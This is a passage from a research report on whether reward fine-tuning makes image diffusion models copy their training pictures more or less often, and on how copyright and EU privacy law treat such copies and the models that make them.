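Methods that remove a concept don't reliably remove individual pictures. Kowalczuk and colleagues could still retrieve at least 97% of the memorized images after applying two standard concept-removal methods. Deleting "car" from a model to stop it reproducing one photograph of a car also removes more than necessary. Reinforcement learning can remove concepts too, as in *ForceForget* (2026), but removing a concept this way would not show that the model has lost particular training images.

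Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unconsciously Forget*, reduced protected content in the newer FLUX models by deleting weights that ordinary prompts don't need. At a medium setting, the share of images for comic-book characters in which a vision-language model found protected content fell from more than 40% to 10%. The strongest setting made images noticeably worse. The method assumes that a small part of the network is responsible for this content, and Kowalczuk and colleagues dispute a similar assumption. The tests also measured recognisable characters and people, so they provide little evidence about copies of particular pictures.

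#### Copies of part of an image

Di, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models* that partial copies can remain after whole-image copies disappear. Their method, FB-Mem, separates the main subject of each image from its background, then compares the whole images, the subjects and the backgrounds in turn.

One study tested methods that change the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.4, generating five images for each of Webster's 500 prompts. Most of the methods eliminated over 90% of whole-image copies, and copied backgrounds became much rarer, but copied subjects remained. A method could therefore look successful on a whole-image score even if the model still reproduced a person or a product against a new background.

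SSCD was excellent at separating full copies from new images, but it sometimes missed nearly identical pictures that differed in one small region. Di and colleagues therefore used MS-SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and structure at several scales. In their tests, MS-SSIM was also at least 12 times as fast as SSCD.

One prompt can also produce copies of several training images. When the researchers generated 20 outputs per prompt, they matched some prompts to as many as 17 different training images. A test that compares each output only with the image belonging to its caption would miss most of these copies. It could also show a fall in copying when tuning had only switched the model from copying one training image to copying another.

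### A test of whether reward fine-tuning changes copying

Stable Diffusion 1.4 is the most practical model for a first test. It came out before the main reward-tuning methods, and Kowalczuk and colleagues describe it as the only model with a comprehensive public list of memorized prompts. The test needs at least four versions of it:

- the original reference model
- a model tuned to a preference reward such as PickScore, without a KL penalty
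- a model tuned in the same way with a KL penalty
- a supervised control, trained for the same number of updates on images the reference model made for the same prompts, whatever their scores

The control separates the effect of the reward from that of further training. If copying rose equally in the control and the tuned models, the reward would probably not be the cause. A fifth version, tuned with the same algorithm but random rewards, would isolate the reward's effect more precisely.

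The researchers should run each kind of training several times, because two runs with identical settings can end differently. They should also save versions of each model during training, because copying may rise and then fall as optimization strengthens. Comparing the two tuned models at the same average reward would show whether the penalty itself makes a difference.

#### Prompts and sampling

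Known memorized prompts can reveal a decrease in copying, but their starting rate is often too high to show an increase. The test should therefore also include prompts that led the reference model to copy in, say, 1% to 50% of its outputs. Researchers should choose these prompts using one set of generated images and measure the starting rate on another. Otherwise, some prompts will qualify by luck, and copying will appear to fall when they are tested again.

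Testing the model on a large sample of ordinary users' prompts would show how much reward tuning changes copying in normal use. Copies produced from the tuning prompts should be counted separately, since any effect may be strongest there. Testing slightly reworded versions of the memorized captions would help to show whether the model had stopped copying an image altogether or only when given the original caption.

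Tests should use the same sampler, number of steps, starting noise and guidance strength for every version of the model. The RADS experiments used 50 steps, a guidance strength of 7.5 and ten starting noise patterns per memorized prompt, which is a usable standard. A second round without guidance would show whether a tuned model had learned to reproduce the effect of guidance on its own.

#### Matching and counting

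An automatic search should compare every output with the whole training set, not just the images known to be memorized. For the control, the search should also cover the images used in its extra training. If the researchers add a model tuned with Diffusion-DPO, the search should cover its stored pairs too. SSCD can find likely matches, and comparing subjects and backgrounds can catch partial copies. People should then inspect the matches without knowing which model made each output. They should also check a sample of the unmatched outputs, in case tuning has changed colours or details enough to hide copies from the software.

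The results should include both the share of outputs that are copies and the number of different training images copied, because tuning could increase one while reducing the other.

#### How many images does it take?

Finding no copies in a small sample can't rule out rare copying. If the true copying rate is p, the chance of seeing no copies in n independent images is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n, at 95% confidence. If a test of 10,000 images finds no copies, the rate could therefore still be as high as about 0.03%. At that rate, a service that generated a million images a day would produce about 300 copies daily.

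Detecting a change takes many more images. For an 80% chance of detecting a change from rate p₁ to rate p₂, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each model needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)².

The table applies this to a doubling of the copying rate.

| Rate before tuning | Rate after tuning | Images needed per model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 235,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |
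| 1.2% | 2.4% | 1,900 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 |

In the first row, the researchers would expect about 24 copies before tuning and 47 afterwards. A few false matches could distort such small counts, so people need to check the matches.

These numbers are correct only if the images are independent, but copies tend to cluster by prompt. If m images come from each prompt and the correlation between their results is ρ, the required number of images grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten images per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, it rises from 235,000 to about 1.3 million. For ordinary prompts, making one image for each of many prompts is better.

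Giving the reference and tuned models the same prompts and starting noise can reduce the number of images needed to detect a rise in copying. If tuning preserved every copy from the reference model and only added new ones, about 78,000 matched pairs would be enough to detect a rise from 0.01% to 0.02%. If tuning also removed some copies, the test would need more pairs.

A research group could easily run this test. Four models at 235,000 images each would require 940,000 images, about half of one percent of the 175 million generated for the attack on Stable Diffusion in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*. Repeating training runs and comparing several models would increase the total. But the prompts that produce copies about 5% of the time need only a few hundred images per model if each prompt supplies one image, so researchers could start with those and look for a large effect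 before running the full test.

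## What do copyright and privacy law say about copies and the models that produce them?

Copyright law can make a developer liable for a copied output, but courts disagree about whether a model that can produce the copy is itself a copy. In November 2025 the High Court in London ruled that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it. A week later, a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's language models contained song lyrics they could reproduce. Both cases went to appeal, and neither appeal seems to have been decided.

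How EU privacy law treats a model depends more directly on how easily the model copies its training images. A model trained on pictures of people counts as anonymous only if the chance of getting their data out of it is insignificant.

No court or regulator seems to have ruled on reward fine-tuning specifically, so its legal consequences are unsettled. The table shows the status of three copyright questions in early December 2026.

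| Question | England | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| May a developer copy works to train a model? | Undecided | Courts have allowed the collecting of training data | Rulings differ, and none covers an image generator |
| Is the model itself a copy? | No, subject to appeal | Yes, for lyrics it memorized, subject to appeal | Undecided |
| Is the developer liable for a copied output? | Undecided | Yes, in the lyrics case, subject to appeal | Undecided for image generators |

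### Copying pictures to train a model

A developer has to copy a picture onto its own computers before training on it. In the United States, the main defence for this copying is fair use, which depends on four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the developer took, and the effect on the work's market. The defence is harder to make if the model gives users copies, because those copies can replace the originals. Reward fine-tuning can't undo the copying done for training, but it could affect the defence by changing how often the model gives users copies.

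In June 2025, two California judges accepted the fair use defence for training language models. Each found the training highly transformative on the facts before him (Levi, Chiruvolu and colleagues, 2025, *Fair Use and AI Training*). In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the plaintiffs did not allege that the model had given users infringing copies. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the evidence showed the model reproducing no more than about 50 words of any of the plaintiffs' books. A developer whose image generator returns whole photographs would have a weaker case.

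In the first US appeal ruling on AI training, by contrast, the Third Circuit upheld a decision that Ross Intelligence had infringed the copyright in Westlaw's case summaries by using material derived from them to build a legal search tool. The court ruled on September 29, 2026 (Law360, *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*, 2026). Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, argues that the reasoning threatens generative AI too (*Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, 2026). Authors Alliance criticises the ruling as a disservice to fair use (*Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, 2026). Ross's tool searched for existing legal material and did not generate new works, so the decision doesn't settle the question for image generators.

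The image cases are at an earlier stage. Artists filed *Andersen v. Stability AI* in January 2023. The defendants are now Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway, and the case has no trial date. PayAuthors, a news service on AI copyright cases, reports in *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) that the next major hearing is on September 29, 2027. It will cover whether the artists can sue as a class and whether the judge can decide any claims without a trial. Getty Images is also suing Stability AI in California over more than 12 million photographs, and the court refused to dismiss most of its claims in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getty's AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability's Bid for Dismissal* (2026).

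German courts have mostly allowed developers to collect training data. A photographer sued LAION, which assembled the web dataset used to train Stable Diffusion, for downloading one of his pictures. Hamburg's regional court rejected his claim in September 2024, and the higher court there upheld the decision in December 2025. Both courts relied on copyright exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large numbers of works.

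### Is the model itself a copy?

#### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty's London lawsuit against Stability AI originally included a claim over the training of Stable Diffusion, but Getty dropped that claim because Stability AI had trained the model outside the UK. Getty kept a claim for secondary infringement, which covers importing or distributing an "infringing copy" that somebody made elsewhere.

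Getty argued that Stability AI's model was an infringing copy because making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. The law firm Burges Salmon points out in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that Getty did not argue that the model stored its photographs. The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that something intangible can be an infringing copy but held that it must contain a copy of the work. According to Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, she found on the evidence that the weights had never contained one.

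She gave Getty permission to appeal. *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, places the Court of Appeal hearing in 2026. The main issue is whether an infringing copy has to contain the work. If Getty wins on that point, a model could be an infringing copy because of how the developer made it, even if it never reproduces a photograph. How often a model copies its training images would then matter much less in this kind of case.

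#### GEMA v OpenAI

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, showed that ChatGPT could reproduce song lyrics. The Munich Regional Court ruled that OpenAI's models themselves contained the lyrics and that this was a reproduction under copyright law, even though the models held them only as probabilities spread across many parameters. The court applied the exception for text and data mining to preparing the training data, but not to memorization in the model (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*).

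The court ordered OpenAI not to store the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. An appeal was still pending in mid-2026.

#### Why the two courts reached different answers

The rulings conflict less than they seem to. Getty did not claim that Stable Diffusion had memorized particular photographs, whereas GEMA's case depended on memorization. The courts also applied different laws, one about dealing in infringing copies in Getty's case and one about the act of reproduction in GEMA's.

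Research on Stable Diffusion could support a claim like GEMA's. If the Munich court's reasoning applies to images, the weights of version 1.4 contain the pictures that the main extraction attack recovered, and anyone who stores the weights in Germany stores copies of those pictures. No court has ruled on this.

Under the same reasoning, a model could still contain copies even if it reproduced them less often after reward fine-tuning. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI & Copyright Case Tracker* summarises the Munich test as whether the model contains the work in a reproducible way, even if extracting it takes further steps. A photograph that a tuned model produces once in 1,000 attempts would probably still meet that test. The test is harder to apply to a picture that only a specially optimized input can recover, like those in *Finding Dori*. A developer could argue that ordinary prompts no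 longer reproduce the picture, and that an input tailored to find it supplies some of the missing information.

#### The position in the United States

In August 2024, Judge William Orrick allowed the artists in *Andersen* to pursue the theory that Stable Diffusion is itself an infringing work. He decided only that their allegations were plausible enough for the case to continue.

The US Copyright Office considered the question in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, released as a pre-publication version in May 2025. The Office thinks the answer depends on whether the model has memorized a substantial amount of protected expression from the work. It reasons that if a model can generate a close copy that the user did not supply in the prompt, the weights must contain the expression in some form. The Office also suggests that effective limits on copied outputs strengthen a fair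 use defence. Judges may find the report persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

### Who is liable for a copied output?

The Munich court held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers, even though users had written the prompts, partly because OpenAI played a central role in producing the answers. In November 2026 an adviser to the EU's highest court similarly suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini model reproduces news articles, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The court often follows its advisers but does not have to.

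#### Disney and Universal v Midjourney

The leading US case about image outputs is *Disney v. Midjourney*, which Disney and Universal filed in June 2025. Warner Bros. later filed a similar suit, and the court combined the two. The studios say that Midjourney infringes copyright directly, by making and showing pictures of their characters, and also through its users. One example they give is the prompt "Chewbacca, screenshot from movie" (Radel-Cormann, 2025, *Lawsuit filed by Disney & Universal against Midjourney*). Midjourney has replied that it cannot police tens of millions of users and relies on copyright owners to report problems (Bloomberg Law, *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*).

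In March 2026, in *Cox v. Sony*, the US Supreme Court limited internet providers' liability for their customers' infringement. Midjourney then asked the judge to reject the studios' claim of contributory infringement, saying there was no evidence that it had encouraged users to make infringing pictures (Mealey's, *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case*, 2026). The studios replied that *Cox* still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. The judge had not ruled on Midjourney's request by mid-October. The court also has not decided the claim of direct infringement, which doesn't depend on this dispute.

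#### Infringing outputs and copies are different things

A copying rate doesn't measure copyright infringement. A faithful reproduction of the *Mona Lisa* is a copy but doesn't infringe, because the painting is out of copyright. A new picture of Chewbacca may infringe even if it matches no film frame, because copyright can protect a character as well as a particular image. SSCD and pixel distance would miss such infringement.

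Reward fine-tuning could increase infringing outputs even if the model copies its training images at the same rate. A reward for matching the prompt should favour a Chewbacca who looks like the one in the films. If the untuned model often got the character wrong, tuning would make more of its pictures recognisable and give the studios more grounds to claim infringement.

Copyright does not protect a general style. In a suit over about 104,000 car photographs, Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt argue that their outputs copy only a photographic "look", according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026). Template copies make this argument harder to make, because the photographer can point to a large part of a particular picture that was copied.

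### The people in the training photographs

A photograph of a recognisable person is personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Most of the copies that the main attack recovered from Stable Diffusion showed a recognisable person. The person pictured usually isn't the photographer, so a copied portrait can affect one person's privacy and another's copyright, and a licence bought from the photographer covers only the copyright.

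#### When does a model count as anonymous?

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, set out a test for AI models in *Opinion 28/2024*, adopted in December 2024. It rejected the idea that every model trained on personal data is automatically anonymous. Two probabilities must both be insignificant for any person whose data went into the training:

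- the likelihood that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model
- the likelihood of getting the data from the model's answers to queries, whether or not the user intended it

Authorities have to consider all the means that somebody is reasonably likely to use, given factors such as cost, time and available technology. They also consider how the developer releases the model. A generator whose weights anyone can download needs stronger evidence than one that only a few employees can use.

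The two probabilities correspond roughly to memorization and the copying rate. If reward fine-tuning made ordinary prompts less likely to produce a portrait, the portrait might still remain in the weights, where an attacker could recover it. A lower copying rate would therefore not be enough to make the model anonymous.

A generator that copies one picture in 10,000 on average may still return one woman's portrait almost every time somebody types her name. Because the test for anonymity covers every person in the training data, that portrait alone could prevent the model from passing.

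The standard becomes harder to meet as attacks require less computation. Webster's one-step test, for example, greatly reduced the computation needed to find suspicious captions. An attack that required too much computation to be likely when a developer first assessed its model may become likely a year later.

According to the Board, a voice model fine-tuned on one person's recordings to imitate that person is not anonymous, because its purpose is to produce that person's data. A generator tuned to make better portraits of one public figure would probably fall under the same rule. A privacy authority could also treat a new likeness of that person as personal data, since personal data doesn't have to be a copy of a photograph.

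#### Later guidance and a different view

The Board's opinion guides national authorities but does not bind courts. France's authority, the CNIL, followed it in July 2025 by recommending that developers assess whether their models are anonymous, partly by trying to extract personal data from them. In September 2025 the EU's highest court ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that data with names removed can be personal for one holder but not for another, depending on whether each could identify the person. This ruling is unlikely to help developers much with photographs of well-known faces, which almost anyone can identify.

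Hamburg's privacy authority had taken a more lenient position in July 2024, arguing that a language model does not store personal data, so holding the model does not count as processing any, although its outputs can contain personal data. The London and Munich courts disagreed in a similar way. The Board's case-by-case test leaves some room for both results, but evidence of extraction is central to it.

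#### What happens if a model is not anonymous?

A model that fails the test can still be legal, but its developer needs a lawful basis for using the data and must respect people's rights, including the right to ask for deletion in some circumstances. Deleting a photograph from the training set does not remove it from a model that has already memorized it. Under the Board's opinion, authorities can order a developer to fix unlawful processing, and in serious cases to delete the dataset or the model.

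A company that tunes another developer's model becomes responsible for its own use of any personal data the model still contains. The Board also expects the company to check whether the original developer obtained that data lawfully.

### The users who write prompts and rate images

Reward fine-tuning can use a reward model trained on the prompts, uploads and ratings of users who may not appear in any training photograph. A prompt linked to an account is personal data about the user, and a history of prompts can reveal their health, religion or sexual interests. An upload may also show a friend or a child who has never used the service.

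A company needs a lawful basis to use this material. It often relies on its "legitimate interests", which requires it to show that the interest is real, that it needs the data, and that users' rights do not outweigh the interest. Users' reasonable expectations are part of that comparison. A user may expect the company to learn from their choice between two pictures without expecting it to train on a family photograph they uploaded for editing.

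Courts have started to apply this test to AI training. In May 2025, in urgent proceedings, the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court accepted that Meta could rely on its legitimate interests, partly because users could object. Private prompts and uploads differ from these posts because nobody has published them.

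How this data could leak depends on the tuning method. The risk is probably greatest with direct preference methods, which train the generator on the preferred pictures themselves. If those pictures were edits of users' photographs, the generator could learn to reproduce recognisable parts of the photographs.

If a company releases its reward model, privacy authorities could apply the Board's test to it separately from the generator. Publishing the raw preference data could expose users more directly than releasing either model, because anyone could read their prompts without an extraction attack.

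### What would change if tuning made copying more or less common?

#### The number of infringing outputs

If tuning doubled a service's copying rate, its legal cost might not double. In the United States, an owner who registered a work in time can choose statutory damages, which a court awards for each work infringed rather than for each copy. These damages normally range from $750 to $30,000 per work, and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.

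If a generator produces 1,000 infringing copies of one photograph, the ordinary maximum for statutory damages is $30,000, but it rises to $30 million if each copy reproduces a different photograph. The number of different images copied can therefore matter more than the share of outputs that are copies, and tuning can raise one while lowering the other. Owners can instead claim their actual losses and the developer's profits, which may depend more on the number of copies.

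#### The evidence available to claimants

A claimant has to show actual copying, not just a vague risk of it. In March 2025 a California court dismissed music publishers' claims that Anthropic was responsible for its users' infringement, but let them refile. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) explains that the publishers had alleged only that unidentified users might prompt the model for lyrics.

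Copyright owners could demonstrate copying with a few requests if tuning turned an occasional copy into the usual result, but they might need thousands if tuning made the copy rare. Developers can also remove this evidence in other ways, such as by blocking prompts. In London, Getty gave up its claim about outputs after Stability AI blocked the prompts Getty relied on, according to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*. Neither blocking prompts nor tuning a model erases copies that users have already received.

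Access to training data helps claimants find copies they would otherwise miss. A court order of September 29, 2026 requires Midjourney to give the studios' lawyers and experts all the image and video data it used to train versions 4 to 8, including captions (PayAuthors, *Magistrate judge approves a protocol*, 2026). For the first time, outsiders will be able to compare Midjourney's outputs with its full training set, which includes the film frames that version 6 reproduced.

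That search would not show whether preference tuning increased the copying, because the experts would also need the pre-tuning weights, which the published terms of the order do not mention.

#### What the developer knew

A US copyright owner can establish direct infringement without proving that the defendant knew about it, but wilful infringement can lead to higher damages. In English law, secondary infringement requires that the defendant knew, or had reason to believe, that the copy was infringing. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Justice Smith said that if Stable Diffusion had been an infringing copy, Stability AI would have known or had reason to know it. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, she cited internal discussions about how often Getty's watermarks appeared.

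Measurements of copying before and after tuning would also be evidence, because a company that found a sharp rise and released the model anyway would struggle to say that the copies were a surprise. It is less clear whether choosing a reward that happens to favour copies would show intent to promote infringement. The studios would probably need more, such as advertising that invited users to make pictures of their characters.

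This gives developers a reason not to look for copies, but EU privacy law encourages them to look, because a developer that claims its model is anonymous must be able to prove it. Under the Board's opinion, an authority can find a developer at fault for failing to document its assessment properly, even if no one has yet extracted a photograph from the model.

#### Tests run before tuning

If a developer fine-tunes a model on a reward after researchers have tested it for copying, the test result is weak evidence about the new version, whether the test found a lot of copying or little. Likewise, a claimant's test of the current version of a service is weak evidence of what an earlier version did two years ago.

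The Board similarly considered that passing a test against known attacks shows resistance only to those attacks. Its opinion does not mention reward fine-tuning, but a developer that relied on a test of the untuned model would struggle to show that the tuned model was anonymous.

The EU published its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in July 2025. Companies that sign its copyright chapter promise to use proportionate technical safeguards to prevent their models from unlawfully reproducing protected training content. The code is voluntary and sets no maximum copying rate.

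Responsibility is less clear when one company builds a generator and another tunes it. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, the second company generally counts as the provider of a new general-purpose model only if its changes used more than a third of the original training compute. Reward fine-tuning usually needs far less. The second company could therefore increase the model's copying without taking on a provider's duties under the EU's AI Act, and the original developer would have tested only the model it released. Copyright and privacy law would still apply to what the second company does with the tuned model.
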